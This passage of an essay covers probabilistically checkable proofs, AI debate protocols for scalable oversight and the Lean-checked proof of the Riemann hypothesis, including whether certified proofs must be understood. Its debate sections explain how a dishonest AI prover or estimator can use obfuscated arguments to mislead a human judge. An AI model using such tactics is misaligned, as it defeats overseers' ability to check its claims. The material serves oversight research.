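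A year later, Sanjeev Arora, Carsten Lund, Rajeev Motwani, Madhu Sudan and Mario Szegedy proved what is now the PCP theorem, building on work by Arora and Shmuel Safra. In the version given in Sudan's *Probabilistic Verification of Proofs*, the checker reads only a constant number of bits. It always accepts a properly encoded proof of a true theorem, and it rejects any supposed proof of a false one with a fixed probability, however long the proof is. Harsha and Sudan's *Small PCPs with Low Query Complexity* reduced the number of bits to 16, with a rejection probability close to 1/2. Twenty independent repetitions would read 320 bits and accept a false statement about once in a million times. However, the encoding is slightly longer than the cube of the original length, so a proof of a million symbols would grow to more than a billion billion.

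The proof must already be formal. In the example, the checker could test all the steps at once only because a formula defines what a correct step is. We can translate the rules of a formal logic into such formulas, but not the standard of what an expert would accept. Babai and colleagues also require the theorem, with all its definitions and axioms, to be in an error-correcting code. Otherwise an author could submit a valid proof of a slightly different theorem, and a checker that reads only a few places would probably miss the change. Passing the check shows that the theorem has a proof, though the submitted proof may contain a few errors that a program can correct.

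Anyone who has a complete formal proof can check it with a kernel, so the practical gain for mathematics has been small. A short certificate would mainly help people who can't store or process a file as large as the Riemann proof. Such a certificate is possible in principle. Micali showed in *Computationally Sound Proofs* that every computation has a short certificate of its correctness, and a kernel's run is a computation. Blockchains already use related systems. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) caution in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* that these systems rely on unproven cryptographic assumptions, which are under increasing scrutiny from AI.

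### Debate

No formula determines whether a step in a written argument is correct, so a person or a model has to judge it. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to check long arguments with little human judgement. One AI system, the prover, makes a claim and splits it into parts. A second system, the critic, picks a part to attack, and the prover splits that part further. This continues until the disputed claim is small enough for a person to judge. If the prover splits each claim into ten parts, a proof of 10,000 steps takes four rounds, and the person judges one step.

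If the proof is wrong, at least one of its parts is wrong, and the same is true within that part, down to a single step. A critic that can always identify a wrong part will therefore lead the person to a wrong step. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that, in theory, this approach lets a fast judge settle any problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if the computation would take astronomically long. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) adds that the judge has to read only a number of bits that grows logarithmically with the problem's size.

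These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) drops that assumption and still needs only a constant amount of human judgement. However, the prover has to write out the whole argument in steps a person could check. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, this human-checkable argument can be far too long to produce even when the AI system's own argument is short.

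### The obfuscated arguments problem

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports on debates between people about physics questions. It found that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate.

They illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that the number is not prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, which nobody has published. Suppose a dishonest prover claims that the number is prime, and splits the claim into two parts:

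1. It has no prime factor below X.
2. It has no prime factor above X, apart from itself.

At least one part is false, but the critic can't tell which, so it has to guess. If it could always choose the half of a range that contains the smaller factor, it would find that factor after about 1,024 halvings. The debate almost always ends at a small range that contains no factor, so the person sees a true claim and rules for the prover.

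An honest prover can argue that the number is not prime by proving that the fast test is reliable. A dishonest critic can reply that this proof must contain a mistake, though it doesn't know where. The two debates look much alike to the judge. In both, one side defends a complicated argument, the other insists that it contains a flaw, and nearly every step the judge inspects is correct.

Barnes and Christiano concede that this example would probably not defeat debate. A judge might learn that mistakes in the proof about the test are much easier to find than factors of RSA-2048, so that failing to find a mistake is stronger evidence that there is none. They had no such remedy for the physics questions. There, a debater can start from a wrong answer and argue for a subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true otherwise, then repeat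 the process. After ten independent subclaims, the chance that all of them are true is about one in a thousand, yet the debater never had to find out which ones are false. Assuming a few false claims then makes the wrong answer easy to defend.

Honest arguments could also be long, and the judge often had to be at least 99 percent confident to rule correctly on their final claims. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if random checks would expose a flaw, either because the argument is short or because it fails only when many steps are wrong.

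### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) replaces the critic with an estimator, which only has to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be true, not find the flaw.

1. The prover gives its answer, and the estimator gives a probability for the claim.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into parts.
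3. The estimator gives probabilities for the parts, including how they depend on one another. Together these imply a new probability for the claim.
4. If the new probability differs from the old one in the direction the prover predicted, the prover gains points in proportion to the difference, and the estimator loses as many.
5. The prover picks one part for the next round, which starts from the estimator's probability for that part.
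6. In the last round, human judgement takes the place of the new estimate.

Suppose the prover claims that ten parts are all true, but one is false and neither side can tell which. The estimator can answer that exactly one part is false and that each is equally likely to be false. This makes the whole claim false but gives each part a 90 percent chance of being true. To score, the prover has to find a part where 90 percent is badly wrong. It can't find the false one, and for the other nine the estimate is only 10 percentage points off. If the prover obfuscates again in the next round, the error shrinks to about one point.

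But a dishonest estimator can use the same trick against a correct proof. If all ten parts are true and the estimator says that exactly one is false, without saying which, its estimate for the whole claim is completely wrong, but its estimate for each part is off by only 10 percentage points. After four rounds with ten parts each, the error is only 1 in 10,000, so the honest prover gains almost nothing by exposing that error.

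The protocol therefore requires the prover to split claims in a stable way. A decomposition is ρ-stable if, whenever each part's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the combined answer is wrong with probability at most ρε. Suppose a drug counts as effective if most studies support it, and two thirds do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the result. If that quarter is chosen at random, each supporting study is wrong with probability 1/4 and the result is certain to be wrong, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are.

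Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that in a debate with d levels, an honest prover that can answer every subclaim and has a ρ-stable decomposition can expect a score of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹. They also prove that a prover that answers a share s of the questions correctly can expect at most s/ρᵈ⁺¹, plus a small margin, against a suitable estimator. This upper bound holds even for unstable arguments, so without stability the protocol may fail to reward correct arguments, but it still doesn't reward wrong answers.

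The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, so it doesn't certify any particular answer. The estimator may need computing power that grows exponentially with the number of parts per round. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists by constructing one from the true answers, so in practice developers would have to hope that training finds one.

The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper contained an error because the definition of stability used the wrong kind of probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and are co-authors of the July 2026 version. The acknowledgements also credit Lean with exposing gaps in the second author's understanding of earlier proofs.

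### Why mathematical proofs are unstable

A proof with n steps holds only if all n are correct. If exactly one step, chosen at random, is wrong, the proof is certain to fail, but each step has a 1/n chance of being the wrong one. So ρ is n, the largest value possible for n parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give mathematical proofs as an example of arguments that depend very precisely on individual subclaims.

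*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) calculates how often such a check catches a wrong claim. In the paper's simpler protocol, the critic either wins by showing that the prover's decomposition is too sensitive, or picks a part at random with probabilities calculated from the decomposition. With a sensitivity limit of ρ and d rounds, a wrong claim fails with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, on every question and whatever the prover's strategy. Suppose a claim rests on a two-thirds majority of 99 papers, and each paper's reliability rests on a similar majority, for three levels in all. One debate then catches a wrong claim with probability at least 1/4³ = 1/64, although the full tree has about 970,000 end points. For a proof with ten parts per round and four rounds, the guaranteed probability is only 1/10⁴ = 1/10,000, which is no better than checking one of its steps at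 random.

Li and colleagues prove that any protocol that can use human judgement only by asking questions needs a number of questions at least proportional to ρᵈ. Even several independent proofs of the theorem would not help much. If ten proofs have 10,000 steps each, one wrong step in each is enough to leave the theorem unproved, and ruling this out still takes about 10,000 checks, the number of steps in one proof.

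Methods with a single prover have a similar limitation. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate needs two equally capable AI systems, one of them truthful. Their alternative needs only one system, which may be dishonest, but it works only for robust computations, whose result stays the same if a small fraction of the human judge's answers are wrong. Guan and colleagues made robust computations less work to check by resetting the AI system to a saved state between questions, so that its answers can't depend on what the checker asked before. In a small experiment with an image classifier as the judge, they needed a median of about 76 judgements, even for computations that used up to 67 million. So few are enough because a wrong result would require many wrong answers. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust by asking several people and taking the majority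 answer. For a proof, a majority vote makes the verdict on each step more reliable, but every step still has to be correct.

### Experiments and mistaken judges

The 2026 experiments mostly test whether debate helps a judge. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes five experiments with 507 people and more than 40 experiments with language models as judges, all about ten scientific and technological discoveries. People corrected mistaken beliefs after a debate, while the weaker models did not. This is a reason for caution about replacing the human judge with a cheap model, but it provides little evidence about long proofs. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) is more encouraging about weak models as judges, but it cites earlier tests in four games where debate did better than the other methods of oversight and every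 method, including debate, succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger.

A judge's mistaken verdicts can also do more damage in training than wrong labels do. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters that have to learn the right answers from the judge's verdicts. On some problems, they make only d mistakes with a perfect judge, but at least a number proportional to d times k if the judge is wrong in k debates. When a model learns directly from labelled answers, k wrong labels add only about k mistakes in the long run.

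### Why a complete formal check avoids the problem

A false claim can survive a debate because nobody finds the flaw, but in Lean a claim fails unless its author proves it. A dishonest prover that says RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X, and none above it, would have to supply formal proofs of both statements. At least one is false and has no proof, so the file would contain a `sorry` or fail to compile, and nobody would have to work out which statement was false.

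The kernel also checks every step, so it catches even a single error in 10,000 steps, which is hard to find by sampling. Even a checker that reads only a few places can avoid the lower bound of Li and colleagues, because that bound treats the judge as a black box. They remark that avoiding it the way classical interactive proofs do would require the ability to "read the code" of human judgement. Anyone can read a kernel's code, which is why the polynomial encoding works for formal proofs.

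Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean to check mathematical subclaims and debate to check less precise ones. A critic could also help people judge whether a formal statement matches the intended theorem by pointing to one suspicious definition. But when a statement rests on thousands of lines of definitions, as the classification of finite simple groups does, one wrong line could change the theorem, so the argument that the statement is faithful is also unstable, and the critic has to find the flaw.

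## Whether a certified proof must also be understood

If a kernel has accepted a proof and the formal statement matches the intended theorem, the theorem is certified, but perhaps nobody knows why it is true. Mathematicians, computer scientists and philosophers have disagreed since the 1970s about how much that matters.

### Three reasons to want more than a certificate

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis gave a three-premise argument for doubting that formal proofs could make software trustworthy.

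1. Mathematicians make so many mistakes that a newly written proof gives little confidence by itself.
2. Confidence comes from what other people do with the proof. They read it, doubt it, simplify it, teach it and use it in their own work, and errors tend to surface along the way.
3. Nobody will do this with the formal verification of a program, because it is long and tedious and has no use elsewhere.

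They concluded that formal verification could never do for programs what proof does for mathematics.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko, also writing in 1979, was responding to the proof of the four-colour theorem. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken had reduced the theorem to a finite list of configurations and checked them by computer, which no person could have done by hand. Tymoczko held that a proof must be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through all of it. Anyone who accepts the four-colour theorem relies instead on evidence that a machine worked properly, much as a physicist relies on an instrument. Tymoczko compared this to a community of Martian mathematicians who revere a genius called Simon. When an argument is too long for the others to check, Simon reports that he has checked it, and "Simon says" becomes an accepted step in Martian proofs. We have better evidence that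 computers are reliable than the Martians have that Simon is, but it is still empirical evidence.

William Thurston, a Fields medallist, argued in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994) that mathematicians produce human understanding, and that a proof is valuable mainly for what it helps people understand. He thought people were uneasy about the four-colour proof mostly because they wanted to know why the theorem was true, rather than because they doubted it. His own experience also gave him reason to worry about unexplained results. Early in his career, he proved a rapid series of theorems about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers, and this drove other mathematicians out of the field even though plenty of problems remained.

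A reliable kernel would overcome the objection of De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, at least about correctness, because it can check a proof that nobody is willing to read. Thurston's concern would remain, since it was not mainly about errors.

### The case for putting correctness first

On one view, a proof has to be correct first, and an explanation can come later and from someone else. Mathematicians routinely use theorems whose proofs they have never studied, but they can't safely use a false theorem, however clear its proof seems.

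In *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, Fukui (2026), a forensic psychiatrist who works with AI and Lean, argues that referees have to judge five things at once: whether the argument is correct, whether it proves what the paper claims, whether the result matters, whether others can follow it, and, indirectly, who deserves credit. A kernel checks only whether the argument is correct, but this is what referees are least able to guarantee for a long proof.

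Human review does not always establish whether a proof is correct. After years of work, the referees for a proof of the Kepler conjecture reportedly said they were "99% certain" of it. Mathematicians announced the classification of finite simple groups as complete in 1983, but one case remained open until 2004. Vladimir Voevodsky found that a key lemma in one of his own papers was wrong years after publication, and thought the error had survived because nobody checks a trusted author's hard technical arguments in detail. Readers do sometimes find errors, as when Nick Katz's questions exposed the gap in Andrew Wiles's first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but few papers get such expert and determined readers.

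On the day Alpöge released the Riemann proof, Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, written without AI. Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. About eight hours later, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. Conrad may already have had doubts, but months of expert reading had not settled whether the proof worked.

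The weak point in this argument is the assumption that someone will explain the proof later. Fukui uses the term "understanding debt" for the gap between knowing that a theorem is true and knowing why it is true, and notes that mathematicians get little credit for explaining another person's proof.

### Two proofs that experts have read

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, which says that among n points in the plane, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than n. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026) reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. They checked the proof by following it, and everyone else has to trust them or read it too.

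Scott Aaronson, one of the two people the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture is named after, reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that its proof has a Lean certificate and that human experts have gone through it and understood it. The startup Physical Superintelligence proved the conjecture in early November 2026, with a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model. The conjecture says, roughly, that if a low-degree polynomial takes values between 0 and 1 on strings of bits, and its value varies noticeably, then some single bit must have a noticeable influence on it. It implies that for yes-or-no questions about random inputs, a quantum computer usually can't get by with exponentially fewer reads of the input than an ordinary one.

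Neither case forces a choice between the two views. The choice arises only when a proof is too long for anyone to read.

### Three results in order of digestion

Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 20, 2026) lists three new results in order from most to least "digested."

- Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu proved that solutions of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, can blow up with no outside force. Their proof is readable.
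- Alpöge and Buckmaster proved the same for the Navier–Stokes equations, which answers the question that OpenAI's September proof had left open. Their strategy is broadly clear: compute an approximate solution numerically, then prove that an exact one lies nearby. The paper still needs proper writing.
- Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis existed only as Lean code.

All three come with Lean proofs, so checking them with a kernel can't distinguish between them. Tao ranks them by how much of each argument people have understood.

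The Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the Riemann proof after a day and left the explanation of its ideas to later work. This counts against the idea that mathematicians won't believe a theorem until they have worked through its proof. Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, reports that contributors merged more than 6,000 changes to the code within a week, which counts against the prediction that nobody would bother with a long formal proof. However, the Riemann hypothesis was the most famous problem in mathematics, and AI agents did some of the work. Most certified theorems will attract far less interest.

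### Shortening and explaining the Riemann proof

The original code was nearly useless as an explanation. Only one of its more than 175,000 files contained comments, according to the Chinese news report *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026). The prose version would have been too long to help much either. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) puts its real length at 60,000 pages and reports that Alpöge later called the figure of 250,000 a joke.

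Volunteers first tried to cut unnecessary code. Then Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic rewrote the whole proof with Claude, in two editions.

| Version | Total lines |
|---|---|
| Alpöge's original, November 20 | 17.5 million |
| The original after volunteers' cuts, November 26 | 13.7 million |
| Sernau's readable edition, November 25 | 478,000 |
| Sernau's compact edition, November 25 | 113,000, of which about 76,000 are code |

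Kernels have accepted the compact edition too, so it gives the same assurance as the original in a form that a person can search and navigate. The readable edition is four times as long, but it is more useful for understanding the argument because it includes documentation and a guide to the files. Dehaye, who used to do research on the zeta function, still doesn't find the proof elegant. Another 2,000 changes did not shorten the readable edition, and they reduced the number of declarations behind the final theorem by only 1.5 percent. Dehaye thinks a substantial improvement needs a new mathematical idea.

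Other people have tried to explain the argument. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) is an illustrated atlas that divides the proof into 14 components and links them to the code. It shows that the analytic part of the proof is fairly easy to follow but the arithmetic part is not.

The analytic part concerns a weighted sum over the primes and their powers up to x, minus its expected value. If the zeta function had a zero with real part 0.7, this difference would have to swing both up and down by about x^0.7. So to rule out the zero, it is enough to prove that the sum doesn't rise above its expected value by much more than √x. The arithmetic part has to prove this upper bound, which is nearly all the difficulty.

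Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide in the style of classical number theory, with help from three AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from a certain kind of upper bound and reduces that bound to thirteen numbered hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. It also works through the simplest case in full. A proof checker's kernel gives a result that covers all thirteen hypotheses without identifying them, while a reader of the guide learns which statements the theorem depends on and can study them one at a time.

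*The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation of the hypothesis but also leaves the arithmetic bound unproved. Both works thus explain only the easier part of the proof.

*On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Liu, 2026) covers both parts in about 700 pages. Liu follows Sernau's arrangement, with AI assistance, but relies only on published mathematics, not on the Lean code. This is the first of these texts that could let a specialist follow the whole argument. But the kernels checked Sernau's code, not Liu's prose, so the written proof needs its own referees. Liu already thanks one reader for pointing out an error.

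### Friedman's appeal to authority

In Proofs and Prompts, Benjamin Friedman believes theorems that Lean has verified but calls believing them "basically an appeal to authority". He follows Descartes's rule of accepting nothing until he is fully convinced of it himself. By that standard, he cannot know that OpenAI's results are true without studying them.

Friedman thinks that doubting a claim also trains the person who doubts it. The mathematician David Bessis gives the example that a straight line meets a circle in at most two points. Trying and failing to picture a line that meets the circle in three points both convinces someone of the claim and improves their mental picture of circles and lines, while running a program does neither.

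An obvious reply is that anyone can rerun the check. Rubinstein published the scripts for it, whereas Simon's Martian colleagues had nothing to rerun. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful cloud server, but Jay reports that an ordinary 12-core machine can build Sernau's edition in one or two hours. People who rerun the check no longer have to trust Alpöge or Anthropic, though they still have to trust the checkers and their own hardware.

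This reply addresses the word "authority" but not Friedman's main concern, because people understand the proof no better after a successful rerun. However, Friedman's standard also rules out most of what mathematicians ordinarily claim to know. Someone who cites the classification of finite simple groups relies on about a hundred authors, and no single referee ever read the whole proof. Friedman's argument is a good reason to keep studying certified proofs, but not a reason to trust Lean less than a journal.

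### What a map of the steps can explain

Splitting a proof into steps helps people see what it depends on. Fukui submitted a paper arguing that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers. A reviewer who had not looked for an error thought the proof was probably wrong and suggested formalising it. To do so, Fukui had to state one step as a separate claim, which the manuscript had not proved. The manuscript had shown that certain polynomials are not squares of other polynomials, but the proof needed their values never to be square numbers. The first does not imply the second, since t² + 1 is not the square of a polynomial but equals 1² when t = 0.

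The reason a proof uses a particular auxiliary construction is harder to learn from its steps. Some maps of the Riemann proof aren't meant to explain this. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), for example, draws each file as a rectangle coloured by its probable field of mathematics, so readers can see how large each part is but not why the proof needs it.

The purpose of one construction in Liu's version is easy to find. Liu introduces an auxiliary prime d, which restricts the sum to certain primes. This brings in a second set of functions related to zeta, whose zeros affect the sum in the opposite direction, so one of these zeros could hide the zero that the proof must rule out. Liu chooses d so that these functions have no zeros in the relevant region. A later step needs this condition, so a dependency graph can lead a reader to the reason for the choice.

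The central construction is a long chain of theta lifts, which are standard operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Liu sets the length of the chain at roughly √x in a list with more than a dozen other quantities, without explaining the choice there. The reason becomes clear only in the final estimate, where the bound on the excess, as a fraction of x, is a slowly growing factor divided by the length of the chain. For the proof to work, this fraction must be about 1/√x, so the chain needs about √x lifts. A much longer chain could not give a correspondingly better bound, because the zeros with real part 1/2 already cause swings of that size.

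This explains the length of the chain but not why anyone would try a chain of theta lifts. Fukui reports that Alpöge wanted to transfer a method that Sergei Stepanov had used for an analogous problem about function fields, and that Claude proposed the length. An analogy with another proof is not a premise of any step, so a dependency graph does not record it. A person has to add that kind of explanation, as Tao did when he explained where the formulas in the Jacobian counterexample come from.

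Fukui argues that such explanations matter because methods spread only through people who understand them. There is already some evidence against this. By November 29, nine days after Alpöge's release, Liu and Axiom had independently used the same strategy to prove the corresponding hypothesis for two large families of number fields, which are extensions of the rational numbers. But this problem was closely related to the original, and Alpöge had expected the method to reach it. Applying the method to a problem nobody had connected with the Riemann hypothesis would better test whether the method can spread without an explanation.
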